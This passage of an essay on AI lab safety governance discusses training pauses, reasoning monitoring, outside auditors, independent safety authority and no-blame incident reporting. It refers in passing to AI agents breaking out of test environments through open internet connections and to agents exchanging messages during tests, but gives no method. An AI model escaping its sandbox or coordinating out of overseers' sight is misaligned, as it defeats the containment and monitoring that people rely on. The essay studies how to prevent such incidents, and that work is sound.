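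A company that is learning should also decide sooner after a warning and should not repeat its mistakes. Now that Anthropic has new rules for its testing partners, another break-in through an unchecked internet connection would reflect much worse on the company than the first four did.

### Pauses, audits and doubtful employees

In its August account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. That requirement would have covered the tests that led to the break-in.

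These steps are a change from early July, when OpenAI repaired a compromised service and resumed testing within days. But by August the company had been publicly embarrassed, was facing questions from Congress, and had found that another model might be dangerously good at hacking. Almost any company would slow down in those circumstances. Stopping because of a warning that no outsider knows about would be better evidence of learning.

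Anthropic's delay comes closer to that. Amodei announced in November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. However, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models only months earlier.

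The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown, used a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. It estimates that keeping up the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

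For the question of careless deployment, how much a delay hurts the company matters more than how much it changes the arrival date. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up nearly half its lead. Such a delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of its competitive position, even though the delay does little to slow the field.

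It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would do so again. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can delay more easily than one that is behind. Anthropic has also dropped its general commitment to pause unilaterally, so it can decide differently next time.

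Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported the same deadline in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only at the end of January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the agreement is only a promise so far, it doesn't show what the companies have learned.

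*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes staff who no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. We can't tell from these sources how common this view is, because people with serious worries have more reason to talk to a reporter. The employees' doubts could even be a good sign if managers act on them.

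The report also describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This restriction would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but would put the most dangerous models where the known break-ins began. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Would independent authority help?

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the management chain that sets release dates, and to be able to stop a deployment without that chain overruling them. Objections should also get a written answer and go to someone outside the chain. Sending them outside the chain matters because when two OpenAI employees put their concerns in writing, the answer came from executives who wanted to keep to the release schedule.

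Coggins, Saeri and colleagues found in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) that OpenAI's formal policy lets the chief executive decide who carries out risk evaluations, what resources they get and whether the evaluations happen at all. OpenAI's newer rules on who may stop or restart a test could limit the chief executive's discretion during an incident, but they wouldn't necessarily apply to a launch. Microsoft has likewise made its deputy security chiefs responsible for risks without saying whether they can block a product.

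Authority alone may not be enough, since JPMorgan's model reviewers had authority and still approved a model they knew was flawed. Barkett and colleagues therefore also want each stage of a deployment to require positive evidence of safety before the next begins. Under this rule, repairing the server would not have been enough for OpenAI to restart in July; somebody would have had to show that the agents could no longer get out. The rule would also slow down harmless work, so a company would probably have to reserve it for its most capable models and riskiest tests.

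### Would no-blame reporting help?

Pilots and other aviation workers can report errors in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which helps the industry learn from mistakes before they cause accidents. NASA runs the system, rather than the FAA, which has the power to punish aviation workers. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, with anonymous reports and no attempt to assign blame. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally instead of reporting them systematically, so useful information never reached the people who could act on it. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had the same kind of information.

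Flying has become much safer since the reporting system began in 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved, so the accident record can't show how much of the gain came from the reports. AI developers may find the system hard to copy. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a few companies run tests with thousands of AI agents, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. Reports would probably have to go to a trusted body that published only the general lesson.

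By contrast, a US federal task force has begun by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning may deter a company from hiding a break-in, but it gives an engineer who forgot to close a connection a reason to keep quiet. Aviation combines penalties for serious violations with protection for people who report honest mistakes.

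### Would outside audits help?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices. Audits would be best at finding long-lasting gaps. An auditor who asked Anthropic for proof that its partners' test machines were offline might have found the open connection months earlier. An annual audit would have done little about OpenAI's restart, because staff made that decision within days.

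Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require them. These evaluators could watch deployment decisions as they happen, but they would still need some way to act on what they see. If they stay for years, they may also come to share the staff's assumptions.

The Boeing crashes show how an inspection can fail when the inspected company does much of the inspecting. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer, and cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The auditors due by December 31 don't meet that standard, because the companies will hire them. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, though the audits can still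 be useful, as financial audits are under the same arrangement.

Auditors also need to know what a company used to promise. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current safety policy will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. A list of each changed commitment, showing whether it became stronger or weaker, would fix this with little effort.

In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues warned against expecting too much from any single measure. They treat safety as a property that emerges from how people, incentives and technology interact, so a company can't install a safety culture as if it were a component. They criticize audits and documentation that focus on the model without an established link to safe outcomes. They recommend some practices, including senior posts for safety staff, honest self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who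 habitually look for what is wrong.

Their warning affects how to judge the proposed remedies, but doesn't make them useless. The number of auditors a company hires isn't very informative by itself. It would be more useful to know how often an objection from an auditor or employee delays a release, and what happens afterwards to the person who raised it.
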